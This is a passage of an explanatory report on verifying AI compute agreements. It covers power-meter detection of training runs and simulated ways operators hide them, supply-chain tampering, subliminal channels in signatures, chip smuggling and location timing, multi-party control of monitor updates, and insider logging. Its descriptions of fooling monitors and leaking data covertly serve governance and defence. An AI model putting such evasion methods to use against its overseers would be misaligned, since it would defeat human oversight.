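and multiply the scores together. Declared work produces an average score of 1, so the product seldom grows large. If the periods are independent, the chance that it ever reaches 1,000 is at most one in 1,000, however long the verifier watches. Training pushes the product up quickly. A period with *p* = 0.01 scores 5, and five in a row give 5⁵ = 3,125, which sets off the alarm after 25 minutes. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the method raised three false alarms.

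The researchers also simulated eight ways in which an operator might try to hide its training, and only one worked well. The strongest version of that method hid up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods, but the combined test still detected 87 per cent of 200 runs within a day. Watching for longer would not have detected most of the remaining runs, because in 25 of the runs the evidence did not build up over time.

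In small experiments with a model of 30 million parameters, the strongest version of hiding also needed 93 per cent more computing to train the model equally well. If that held for large models, a forbidden run of eight weeks would take more than fifteen. The operator would still have about a one-in-eight chance of escaping detection, which a company might find too low but a determined government might accept.

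Companies keep power measurements of whole facilities private, so outsiders haven't been able to test the method on a real one. Detecting a regular rhythm in the power supply also doesn't prove that training is happening, because some permitted work, such as processing large batches of text, may produce a similar rhythm. Equipment that smooths a building's power demand to help the electricity grid could remove the rhythm altogether, so the meter has to sit between that equipment and the chips.

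### How much computing can a meter rule out?

If an agreement limits the total amount of computing instead of banning training, power measurements are much weaker evidence of compliance. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that an NVIDIA A100 chip used between about 0.8 and 19.5 picojoules per operation, depending mostly on the number format, which sets how precisely the chip calculates. The same amount of energy can therefore correspond to very different amounts of computing.

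They define β as the largest amount of hidden computing that the meter cannot rule out, as a share of what the chip could do in the same time using the declared number format. It depends on *h*, the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses. With their measurements, and with the verifier able to confirm the declared format, it comes to roughly

β = the smaller of 2.13*h* + 0.26 and 2(1 − *h*)

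The first expression is the limit set by energy. More declared work means more uncertainty about how much electricity that work should have used, and hidden work can fit within that uncertainty. The second is the limit set by time, because hidden work can use only the capacity that declared work leaves free. The factor of 2 appears because the chip can do simpler arithmetic twice as fast. The two limits meet when declared work uses 42 per cent of the chip, where β is 1.16. At that point the meter can't rule out a hidden workload larger than everything the chip could have done in the declared format.

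This is a worst case that assumes every uncertainty favours the cheater at once. In a demonstration, the researchers hid work that used 0.41 of the chip's capacity, equivalent to nearly ten hours of full-speed computing a day, without using more energy than the declared work could account for. The true limit for this chip lies between the two figures.

The verifier can lower β by learning or assuming more. Each row of the table adds to the one above it.

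| What the verifier has besides the meter | β |
|---|---|
| Confirmation of the declared number format | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from running it again | 0.34 |
| An assumption that the hidden work is of a kind already measured | 0.071 |
| An assumption that the chip was never in its cold, idle state | 0.059 |

The second row depends on knowing how fast the operator ran the chip, which affects its energy use. There is no method ready for checking this from outside, and without one β stays near 1. The last two rows depend on assumptions that a cheater might violate. All the figures come from A100 chips and their built-in energy counters, and nobody has yet extended the calculation to a building full of chips.

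The weak limit on total computing is consistent with the coil's success on the H200, because the coil recorded fine patterns in the current, while β uses only total energy. The coil was also tested against an operator that did not adapt, whereas the calculation of β allows for the most capable cheater the hardware permits. An adaptive operator might well evade the coil more often than the 188 detections suggest.

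The gateway and the meter can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. The gateway's hashes commit the operator to a record of the questions its chips answered, which the verifier needs to rerun the declared work and estimate its energy use. The meter can reveal work whose results never leave the building. But both work only at sites the verifier knows about.

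## What if the cheating happens in the supply chain?

A secret site has no gateway or power meter, but its chips still have to come through a supply chain. Monitors do too, and if someone weakens one at the factory or in transit, later checks may confirm only that the weakened device is running as delivered.

### What the manufacturer controls

A manufacturer that kept copies of its chips' attestation keys, or certified an extra one, could produce valid reports for a machine that doesn't exist. The manufacturer also writes the firmware, the lowest layer of software, which runs before the monitor loads and helps measure it. Chips usually accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, which prevents the operator, but not the manufacturer, from altering it.

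The manufacturer can also change a chip after selling it. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, NVIDIA could add location checks to its chips with a firmware update. A firmware update could also make a chip falsify its reports about itself.

A chip company has little commercial reason to sabotage its own products, but its government might order it to, and a rival government will take that possibility seriously. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chips. NVIDIA denied that there were any, but it is much harder to prove that a chip has no back doors.

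### What inspectors can learn from a chip

Inspectors can review the design files, compare a chip's behaviour with that of a trusted sample, or grind a chip down and photograph each layer under a microscope. The photographs show whether the wiring matches the design. But the grinding destroys the chip, so the photographs are only indirect evidence about the chip installed in the building.

A 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, cited by Cankaya and colleagues, reviews the checks available during design and manufacture and concludes that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Chip designers buy some of their circuits from other companies, and these may contain hidden functions. A factory can alter the impurities that make a transistor work without changing the wiring. Someone can also swap the silicon inside the finished package, and no software update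 can repair any of these problems.

Combining techniques may work better. A monitor is also easier to examine than an AI chip because it can use an older processor with far fewer transistors. Cankaya and colleagues avoid the problem by designing their gateway so that both sides never have to trust the same processor.

### Matching a program to its source code

Software is easier to check, because every copy is identical and examining one doesn't destroy it. But people read source code while machines run the program compiled from it, and someone may tamper with the program in between. Intruders did this at SolarWinds, an American maker of network-management software. The company signed the altered updates, and up to 18,000 customers installed them in 2020.

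Reproducible builds make such tampering visible. Developers hold constant everything that might vary, such as timestamps and the order of files, so that the same source code always compiles to the same program, bit for bit. If the manufacturer, the operator and the verifier each compile the monitor and get the same hash, an intruder could have altered the program only by compromising all three machines in the same way. A doctored compiler that all three had downloaded could still insert the same change into each copy, so the compiler also needs to be built reproducibly and its hashes compared.

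A manufacturer might also publish a clean version of the monitor and send an altered one to a single building. A public log of software releases makes this hard to hide. If machines install only software whose hash is in the log, the manufacturer has to log the altered version too, and outsiders can ask why it exists. Apple keeps such a log for the servers that handle some of its users' AI requests.

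### A seismometer on a rival's soil

Governments faced the problem of a sealed foreign monitor during the Cold War, while negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. Small underground explosions are hard to tell from earthquakes at a distance, so each side would have placed seismometers on the other's territory. The instruments would have sat in boreholes and sent their readings home over lines the host country controlled. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, described the cryptography for such a system in papers including *Message Authentication Without Secrecy* (1979) and *How to Insure That Data Acquired to Verify Treaty Compliance Are Trustworthy* (1988).

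The inspector feared that the host would replace the recording of an explosion with one of a quiet day. Encrypting the readings would prevent this, because the host couldn't produce a convincing message without the key. But then the host couldn't read the messages sent by a foreign instrument on its soil, and they might contain much more than seismic readings.

The solution was to authenticate the readings without hiding them. The instrument sends each reading unencrypted, with a tag computed from the reading and a secret key stored in a tamper-responding package. The host can read every number that leaves the country but can't change one without invalidating its tag.

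However, anyone who holds a shared key can forge records with it, so the inspector could fake the record of an explosion that never happened. Public-key signatures solve this only if the inspector has not kept a copy of the private key. In Simmons's 1988 solution, the host, the inspector and outside parties each contribute a key, so nobody can forge a record alone.

The host also has to worry that the signatures themselves could carry hidden information. Many signature methods use a fresh random number, which gives each message a vast number of valid signatures. An instrument that picked one of 1,024 signatures according to a secret code could pass on ten bits of information, and the host would see only a valid signature. Simmons called this a subliminal channel. *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (1984) explains it with a story about two prisoners whose warden reads all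 their letters.

Even a leak of ten bits can matter a great deal. In *The History of Subliminal Channels* (1998), Simmons recalls a plan the United States considered in 1978. It would have let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles were in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Ten bits are enough to identify one silo in 1,000. Simmons later found that a single signature under the US Digital Signature Standard could carry a couple of hundred hidden bits.

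The operator of the building with 10,000 AI chips has similar reasons to worry about a monitor that the verifier supplies. If the monitor signs one root a minute and hides 200 bits in each signature, it can leak 36 kilobytes a day, enough for passwords or a list of customers. If it signs each of a million job records, it can leak 25 megabytes. A signature method that allows only one valid signature per message prevents the monitor from hiding data in its signatures.

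### Choosing one device out of ten

Random selection lets a host check a device it isn't allowed to open. Suppose the inspector delivers ten identical seismometers. The host picks one at random to install and takes the other nine apart. If the inspector has doctored one of the ten, the host has a nine in ten chance of dismantling it, and with two or more doctored, the host is certain to dismantle at least one.

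The method depends on how well the examination detects doctored devices. The table shows the inspector's best chance of getting a doctored device installed without the host finding another doctored one among the nine.

| How often the host recognises a doctored device | Inspector's best strategy | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Always | Doctor one | 10% |
| Half the time | Doctor one or two | 10% |
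| One time in ten | Doctor nine or ten | 39% |
| Never | Doctor all ten | 100% |

A host that recognises only half the doctored devices is therefore as safe as one that recognises them all. But random selection gives little protection against changes that are very hard to see, such as altered impurities in a chip. It also can't reveal a weakness in the agreed design, because all ten devices will match the drawings.

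The same procedure works if the operator buys the monitors and the verifier picks some at random to take home and examine. The verifier has to choose after delivery, and neither side should be alone with a monitor selected for installation before it is in place.

### Signed statements about origin

So far, the danger has been a compromised monitor, but the supply chain manager may also be the monitored party and have a reason to hide what it bought or where it sent the goods. The usual safeguard is a provenance statement, a signed record of what an item is, who made it and what went into it.

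Software developers have several systems for guarding against supply-chain tampering. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades the evidence of how a program was built. Level 1 requires a provenance statement. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign that statement, and level 3 also requires the service to keep its signing key out of the developers' reach.

Another system, in-toto, covers a series of steps. The project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps and who may perform each. Whoever performs a step signs the hashes of what they received and what they passed on, and a checker confirms that these match from one step to the next. SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), from the Internet Engineering Task Force, adds a public log. Once a supplier has registered a signed statement and received a receipt, it can't quietly withdraw or backdate the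 statement.

These systems can also cover AI models and physical goods. A statement about a model might contain hashes of its weights, its training data and the model it started from. For chips, the parties can sign lists of serial numbers. If the factory's signed list has 10,400 chips and the building's has 10,000, comparing the lists shows which 400 went missing and who had them last.

A signed supply-chain record, like any signed log, shows who said what and when, but the statement may be false. The maker of a model may leave a dataset off the list of those it used. Physical goods are harder to verify than software, because a serial number is only a label, whereas a hash depends on every bit of the software. A manager can sign for 10,000 chips even if some of the boxes are empty.

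The signer may also be the attacker. In early 2024, a maintainer who had spent about two years earning other developers' trust put a back door into XZ Utils, a compression tool used in most Linux systems. An accurate provenance statement would have listed that maintainer as the source. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the back door after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than usual.

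### Half a million missing chips

AI chip smuggling shows how a supply chain manager can get around paperwork. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is a chance to divert it. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026.

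The estimate is very uncertain because it has to include smuggling that nobody has detected. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed just over ten schemes. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to identify likely routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

In May 2025, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of diversion and pointed out that one of the company's systems weighs nearly two tonnes. On 3 December 2026, he told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026).

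### Timing a chip's reply

A chip's location is easier to check than its paperwork, because no signal can travel faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a fresh random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. In *t* milliseconds, light can travel out and back over a distance of at most

*d* = 150 × *t* kilometres

Suppose a company says its chips are in Singapore, and a server there gets a reply from a chip within 3 milliseconds. That chip must be within 450 km of the server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, and a signal through optical fibre would need at least 26 milliseconds to get there and back. Servers in several places can narrow down the location further.

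A slow reply proves much less, since the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. Smugglers can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but they can't make it seem closer. A machine in Singapore that forwards the random number to the chip in Shenzhen doesn't help them, because the signal still has to travel to Shenzhen and back. They would need a copy of the chip's key, so that the machine in Singapore could answer by itself.

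*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares this method with inspections in person, by post and by video, inventory software, and other ways of locating chips, including GPS. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner in October 2026 that only timing and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough.

The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs. Physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than timing did. CSET says the best approach would probably combine timing with a few inspections. IAPS's 2024 paper *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a timing system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

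Timing can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to CSET figures reported at third hand in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). An unexplained delay of a fifth of a millisecond causes that much uncertainty. Timing can therefore distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, but an operator could move 400 chips to a secret hall across town unnoticed. Timing also doesn't show who is using a chip, so it can't stop a forbidden customer from renting one over the internet.

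Timing checks also require a chip to be switched on and connected. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that timing reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. Smugglers can keep a chip offline permanently, in which case its failure to respond is a clue. But at a failure rate of 5 per cent a year, about 500 of the building's 10,000 chips would stop responding for innocent reasons. That is enough to hide the sale of 400 working chips unless inspectors examine the failed ones, as they would with sealed enclosures.

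### Fingerprints instead of keys

Someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences instead, so there is no key to steal. Happel works at TamperSec, a hardware security company.

Their test makes a GPU's many small processors race to increase a shared counter. The order in which they reach it differs slightly from chip to chip. A number called a seed sets which processors take part and how long each one waits, so every seed produces a different fingerprint. Before a chip is sold, the verifier records its fingerprints for many seeds. Later, the verifier sends the chip one of those seeds, compares the result with its records, and times the reply. It uses each seed only once, so nobody can replay an old answer.

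Tee and Happel tested this on 24 NVIDIA H200 chips, with two seeds and ten runs per seed on each chip. A single run identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time. Taking the better match of two runs raised this to 100 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 98.5 to 100. If the single-run rate held in the example building, each round of checks would produce about 120 mismatches. The number could be higher, because similar fingerprints are more likely among thousands of chips than among 24.

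The length of each run may be a bigger obstacle. A run took about 2.9 seconds, while the journey the verifier is trying to time takes a few milliseconds. A smuggler who made the calculation 1 per cent faster, for example by overclocking the chip, would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide the round trip between Singapore and Shenzhen. Tee and Happel acknowledge this danger in general terms. They have also not yet shown that fingerprints stay the same as a chip ages, warms up or travels, or that nobody can simulate a chip well enough to predict them.

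Weekly checks for five years would need 260 seeds per chip. With eight recorded runs per seed, as in the experiment, recording the fingerprints would take about an hour and forty minutes per chip before sale. Whoever holds the records also has to keep them secret, because a smuggler with a copy could answer every challenge without the chip.

### The seller as monitor

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neocloud" providers (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the export rules. NVIDIA said that the software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that staff would continue to check chips at customers' sites.

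Fleet Intelligence began as an optional service, according to Wccftech. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) describes a program on the customer's machine that collects data about the chips and sends it to NVIDIA's cloud. The service also uses communication delays to assess where chips are, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

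The service works with NVIDIA's Hopper chips, such as the H100 and H200, but Voltgrid News reports that NVIDIA supports its signed attestations only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. For Hopper chips, an auditor has to rely more on what the customer's machine reports. NVIDIA's announcement also gave no start date and set no penalty for providers that refuse.

A US bill, the Chip Security Act, would make some form of checking compulsory. The version a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported AI chips, "to the maximum extent practicable". Options include timing and periodic on-site audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that periodic audits need not be random, so a company that knows when the auditors are coming could prepare.

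The bill is now part of the negotiated text of the annual US defence bill, released on 8 December 2026, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Both houses of Congress still had to vote on that text. A few days earlier, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had backed a set of chip export measures for the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

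Under the bill, chip companies would receive the location data and notify the authorities only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill. This would keep most customers' data out of government hands. It would also make the seller the monitor, and NVIDIA may lose sales by exposing a smuggler's front company, which pays for chips like any other customer.

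The company's interests may already have affected the debate. In March 2026, an industry association that includes NVIDIA called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives had privately said the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment on Foster's account.

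An independent body could run the timing servers and receive the replies directly, leaving NVIDIA to supply only the chips and certificates. The regulator would then learn about a missing chip at the same time as the seller. Foreign customers would still worry, as the hosts of Simmons's seismometers did, because a foreign company's software would be sending data out of their buildings. They could limit what the data reveals by insisting on an open format that they can read before the data leaves.

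## Who should hold the keys, the off switch and the right to update?

Somebody has to be able to alter, pause or remove a monitor, because software has bugs, hardware breaks, disks fill up and agreements end. NVIDIA, for example, can change its tracking software after customers install it, and the supplier of any other monitor will want the same power. A person who can lawfully make such changes doesn't need to forge a signature or break a seal to interfere with the monitoring. In the building with 10,000 AI chips, these powers would probably fall to the following parties unless an agreement said otherwise.

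| Power | Lawful way to disable the monitor | Holder by default |
|---|---|---|
| Signing updates | Issue a version that ignores some jobs | The monitor's manufacturer |
| Listing approved versions | Approve a weaker version | Whoever publishes the monitor program |
| Managing the log's signing key | Retire the key, so that readers reject new records | The operator's administrators, unless protected hardware holds the key |
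| Choosing what to record | Exclude short jobs or certain accounts | The deployer |
| Setting retention | Let records expire before anyone asks for them | The deployer |
| Ordering maintenance | Switch the monitor off for repairs | The operator |
| Consenting to the monitor | End the agreement that put it there | The operator, or its government |

Iran used the last of these powers when it had the IAEA's cameras removed. The others attract less attention because they have everyday uses. If the operator took the monitor down for six hours of maintenance every night, a quarter of the building's computing would go unmonitored, and every gap would have a genuine work order.

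By default, the verifier doesn't hold the keys, the off switch or the right to update the monitor. Giving it all three would be risky, because a verifier that could change the monitor on its own could also use it to copy customers' data or halt the building's operations. The usual solution is to require several parties to exercise these powers together.

### Three of five, or four of five?

In the simplest arrangement, five holders each have a private key, and the monitor carries out an instruction only if at least three of them sign it. A threshold signature achieves the same result with a single key. Each holder has a share of it, and any three can use their shares to produce one ordinary signature without assembling the whole key.

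If the rule requires *k* signatures from *n* holders, *k* of them must collude to misuse the power, and *n* − *k* + 1 must refuse in order to block its use. With three of five, it takes three holders to misuse the power and three to block it. With four of five, it takes four to misuse it but only two to block it. The two numbers always add up to *n* + 1, so for a fixed *n*, requiring more signatures makes misuse harder but lets fewer holders block a legitimate action.

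Suppose each holder independently has a 10 per cent chance of agreeing to an abusive instruction and a 10 per cent chance of refusing a necessary one.

| Signatures required | Chance that enough collude | Chance that enough refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

How many of the five holders should have to approve a decision depends on what happens if they can't agree. If they deadlock over deleting old records, the records stay and need more storage, so deletion could safely require all five. A deadlock over a security repair leaves the monitor open to attack, which is a reason to require only three. A lost key counts as a permanent refusal, so under a four-of-five rule, one lost key gives each remaining holder a veto.

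These figures assume that the holders decide independently. If two of the five work for the same company and always act together, the chance of misuse under a three-of-five rule rises from 0.9 to 2.8 per cent. If three work for the same company and always act together, the chance is 10 per cent, because that company can supply all three signatures. Holders in separate companies may also count as one if the same government can instruct them all. Five of the operator's managers would therefore make a much weaker group than the operator, the chip maker, the regulator, a customers' association and a foreign treaty partner.

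### Who may replace the monitor's software?

A monitor that accepts no updates is safe from a dishonest manufacturer after delivery, but it keeps every flaw it shipped with. If it accepts updates, the manufacturer can fix those flaws but can also replace the whole program with one that records nothing. Carmakers have this power over entire fleets. *Automotive HSMs* (2026) describes how a carmaker's root key authorises other keys, which sign the software for the car's parts. An intruder who takes over this process can distribute validly signed malicious software on a large scale.

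A waiting period before updates gives other parties time to object. If the monitor installs an update only fourteen days after publication, the verifier can compile the source code, test the new version and raise an alarm. But if the update repairs a flaw, the monitor remains vulnerable for those fourteen days, and attackers can find the flaw by studying the published repair.

A public release log makes it hard to send a secret version to one building, but it is less useful if outsiders can't tell what a release does. Google publishes and signs the firmware for its protected virtual machines, but *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* notes that Google has not published the source code, so outsiders can't rebuild the firmware and compare it with the published version. A customer can confirm that a machine started the firmware Google intended, but would have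 to reverse-engineer that firmware to find a back door.

Joint approval can stop a bad update even if its author doesn't mind being seen. Neither a log nor a delay can do that alone. Joint approval is slower, though, and it adds little if the other signers approve code they haven't examined. The three methods work better together. For example, three of five key holders could approve an ordinary update, which would then appear in the log and wait fourteen days. For an urgent repair, four of five could skip the wait.

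*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the technical volume of the flexHEG report, suggests different approval thresholds for different changes. Replacing the whole system might require a large majority, and adjusting a setting within an agreed range a smaller one. An update can also change who approves later updates. Under a plain three-of-five rule, three key holders could use such an update to remove the other two permanently, so changes to the list of key holders should have the highest threshold.

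The operator may also decline to install an update it dislikes. One remedy is to make the chips require a current licence that specifies the oldest version they may run. If each licence lasts three months, the operator can ignore a new version for up to three months. Shorter licences reduce that delay, but they create more work for the operator and more chances for a missed renewal to stop the chips in the building.

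### From the chip's owner to a group of states

FlexHEG chips would enforce rules as well as record work, so control of their updates would matter even more. Petrie and colleagues leave open who should have that control, and consider arrangements ranging from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states.

If the owner has control, it decides which updates to install and which claims to prove. This arrangement can be enough for a verifier that only wants evidence, because the signed report identifies which version of the rules the chip was running. The owner can refuse an unreasonable demand for proof, and the verifier then has to respond by other means, such as sanctions or an end to chip sales.

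For the other end of the range, Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a small group of approvers, each a major state or a bloc of states:

1. Every approver must sign a change to the rules.
2. Each version expires after a fixed time, such as three months, and a chip without a valid version locks.
3. If the approvers can't agree on a new version, a majority of them can extend the current one.

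Requiring unanimity prevents a majority of states from imposing a rule that hurts one of them, but it also lets the approver most willing to take risks decide how strict the rules are. Expiry forces everyone onto the current version. The extension prevents a single approver from shutting down the world's chips by refusing to sign. A state that had secretly learned to unlock its own chips would have a strong motive to refuse.

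Extensions can be abused too. If one signature were enough, a state could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centres. Requiring a majority makes this harder, but with only three approvers, two can withhold an extension and make demands of the third. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of a solution to further research, but suggest that the approvers' signing devices could number everything they sign and block conflicting versions.

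States could also vote on changes, with *k* of *n* votes needed to pass one. Aarne and Petrie expect each major state to insist on enough votes to veto a change by itself, and to make its representatives vote as a bloc if it has several. A veto takes *n* − *k* + 1 votes (Aarne and Petrie give *n* − *k*, which is one too few).

A fallback set of rules would make losing a vote less dangerous. It would allow small-scale computing whatever the approvers decided, so nobody could use the system to ban small AI models everywhere. But if the fallback rules had a security flaw, nobody could repair them without the users' cooperation.

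### Who may read the records?

Read access to a log needs its own rules. A million job records a day could show which customers are growing, when a developer starts a large training run and perhaps which projects are military. A verifier with unlimited access could easily spy, and an operator that expects spying has good reason to refuse the monitor altogether.

Encryption can let one party store the records without being able to read them. The monitor could encrypt each record so that three of five key holders have to cooperate to open it. This limits who can start a search, but once the key holders have opened a record, any of them can copy it.

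A narrower approach is to disclose only the answer to an agreed question, such as whether a training run stayed below a computing limit. The agreement would also have to restrict the questions, because a verifier who can keep choosing new limits can halve the remaining range with each yes-or-no answer. Ten answers would narrow the amount of computing to about a thousandth of the original range.

For harder questions, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that a language model inside the building could read the detailed logs and report only whether the work complied. The operator could then check that nothing else left the site. Anyone who could update that model would gain much of the power the arrangement was meant to keep from the verifier, so its updates would need joint approval too.

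Another compromise is to delay access to the logs. They could stay on site, like an aircraft's flight recorder, until an incident justifies opening them, or the regulator could receive them later, when they contain fewer valuable secrets. With a six-month delay, though, the regulator would learn about a forbidden eight-week training run months after it had finished. Either way, the verifier would need the logs' hashes from the start, and preferably an encrypted copy stored elsewhere.

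Old records can reveal more as methods improve. A verifier could search last year's logs with this year's software, so anyone who has disguised a forbidden job well enough to pass today's checks should worry about being caught later. Honest operators should also be concerned, because they would be consenting to searches by tools that don't exist yet.

### Two people in the room

Companies usually guard against a dishonest employee by requiring them to involve a second employee. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to companies that develop the most advanced AI. Security Level 5, a term from a RAND report, means protection that could plausibly withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The standard is a preliminary draft, and the non-profit task force behind it wants companies to be able to reach that level by 2028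 or 2029.

Under the draft, two authorised people would have to approve sensitive operations on the most important models and on the keys that protect them. The company could enforce this by splitting a key so that neither person knows all of it. Two people with the highest internal clearance would also have to be present at all times in the rooms that house the protected systems. They would escort anyone without that clearance, including maintenance staff from suppliers, and log their actions.

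Two people can still collude, so the draft repeats NIST's advice to consider rotating the pairs. It also repeats NIST's warning that a second approval may take too long in an emergency. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough to keep out foreign agents, and they leave open whether governments would have to help.

These rules protect a company from spies and rogue employees, but they do much less for a verifier who distrusts the company. Both people required by the two-person rule work for the company, so a director could satisfy the rule by ordering both of them to switch off a monitor. The draft also makes the company's chief security officer or site security manager responsible for accrediting the site. For the monitor in the building with 10,000 chips, the second person should work for the verifier. Keeping one such person on site around the clock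 would take at least five full-time staff, since a week has 168 hours. It would be cheaper to give the verifier's office half of a split key and send someone only for physical repairs.

### Records that leaders cannot erase

Senior managers are the hardest insiders to control because the people who enforce the rules report to them. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, point out that executives can often override security controls, justify unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. They worry that an executive could secretly train an AI system to serve the executive's own interests. *AI-Enabled Coups*, from the research organisation Forethought, concludes that security must work against even the most senior insiders.

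*AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* argues that companies should at least log all internal use of their most advanced models, search the logs for signs of trouble and follow up on what they find. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes that they tell regulators confidentially whether they log every interaction and roughly how many people have each kind of access. It also quotes a February 2026 report in which Anthropic said its security standard at the time, ASL-3, did not cover "sophisticated insiders".

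A log does little to restrain a chief executive who can delete it. Forethought recommends storing the hashes of finished models in several safe places, and Banerjee and Aarne recommend write-once storage and joint authorisation for training data. The same methods could protect usage logs. Every hour, the company could send an encrypted copy of the log to an outside custodian and its root hash to the board, the auditor and a regulator. If deleting the log required approval from four of five key holders, only one of whom worked for the company, no executive could order it alone.

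The record should also cover each use of these powers. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes recording who acted on an AI system's output and who could have overruled them. For AI agents, it adds that the system watching the agent should write the record, never the agent. If the same approach were applied to the monitor, an entry would name whoever ordered the maintenance and whoever could have refused. An executive might still get the monitor switched off, but could not later blame a technician for the decision.

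Companies have reasons to resist logging. It takes time and money, and Forethought notes that a court could demand the logs and use them as evidence against the company. A leader could also remove the safeguards before misusing the AI. Forethought replies that removing them has a downside for the leader once other powerful people rely on them, and that many abusers may be opportunists who would act only if they already had the means. That is plausible for a company with an independent board, but much less so for one whose founder controls the votes.

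### Secret legal orders

A government can compel a company to use its powers over a monitor and forbid the company from telling anyone. In 2013, a US court ordered Lavabit, an encrypted email service, to hand over the private keys that protected its customers' traffic. The owner eventually complied and then closed the service, but at first could not legally explain why.

The Ritual engineer's post describes how such orders could compromise protected hardware. One order could force a cloud company to capture the encrypted data that passes through its systems, and another could force a chip maker to reveal a processor's keys. Together they would expose everything, though neither would be enough alone. The engineer acknowledges that this is partly speculation, since it assumes that Intel and AMD keep copies of the root keys. The scenario also relies on national security letters, which US law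 limits to certain records, such as subscriber and billing details. An order for a signing key would probably need another legal basis, as it did in Lavabit's case.

An order for a monitor's manufacturer to sign an altered update may be more dangerous than an order to reveal data, because the update could falsify every later record. A public release log offers some protection, because outsiders can notice the altered version in it, and a gag order on the manufacturer doesn't bind them.

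The key holders should also be spread across countries, with no more than two in any one country under a three-of-five rule, so that no single government can compel or block a signature. Under a four-of-five rule, a government with two holders in its country could block every repair. The same limit should apply to the keys that decrypt the records, because a court that can reach three holders can open the whole log.

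## What must AI deployers record today, and who can check it?

A government that can secretly order a company to weaken a monitor can also pass laws requiring companies to keep records and show them to outsiders. The AI laws passed so far mostly require companies to write logs or reports, and contain little about proving that nobody has changed them. US stockbrokers have followed stricter record-keeping rules for decades.

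### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets detailed logging rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks, notice substantial changes to the system and monitor it in use. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep whatever logs it controls, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, set a different period.

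Article 12 lists specific contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who checked the result. The provider of a hiring system has to infer what to log from the article's general aims, and might reasonably disagree with a regulator about whether logging an applicant's score is enough or the log should also include the application.

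None of the three articles requires tamper evidence or mentions hashes, signatures or outside copies. Article 15 does require high-risk systems to withstand attacks, but only by "unauthorised third parties", which excludes the deployer's own administrators. A company that gives the authorities incorrect information risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent of its worldwide turnover, but if the information comes from an edited text file, the authorities may have no way to tell from the file that it is incorrect.

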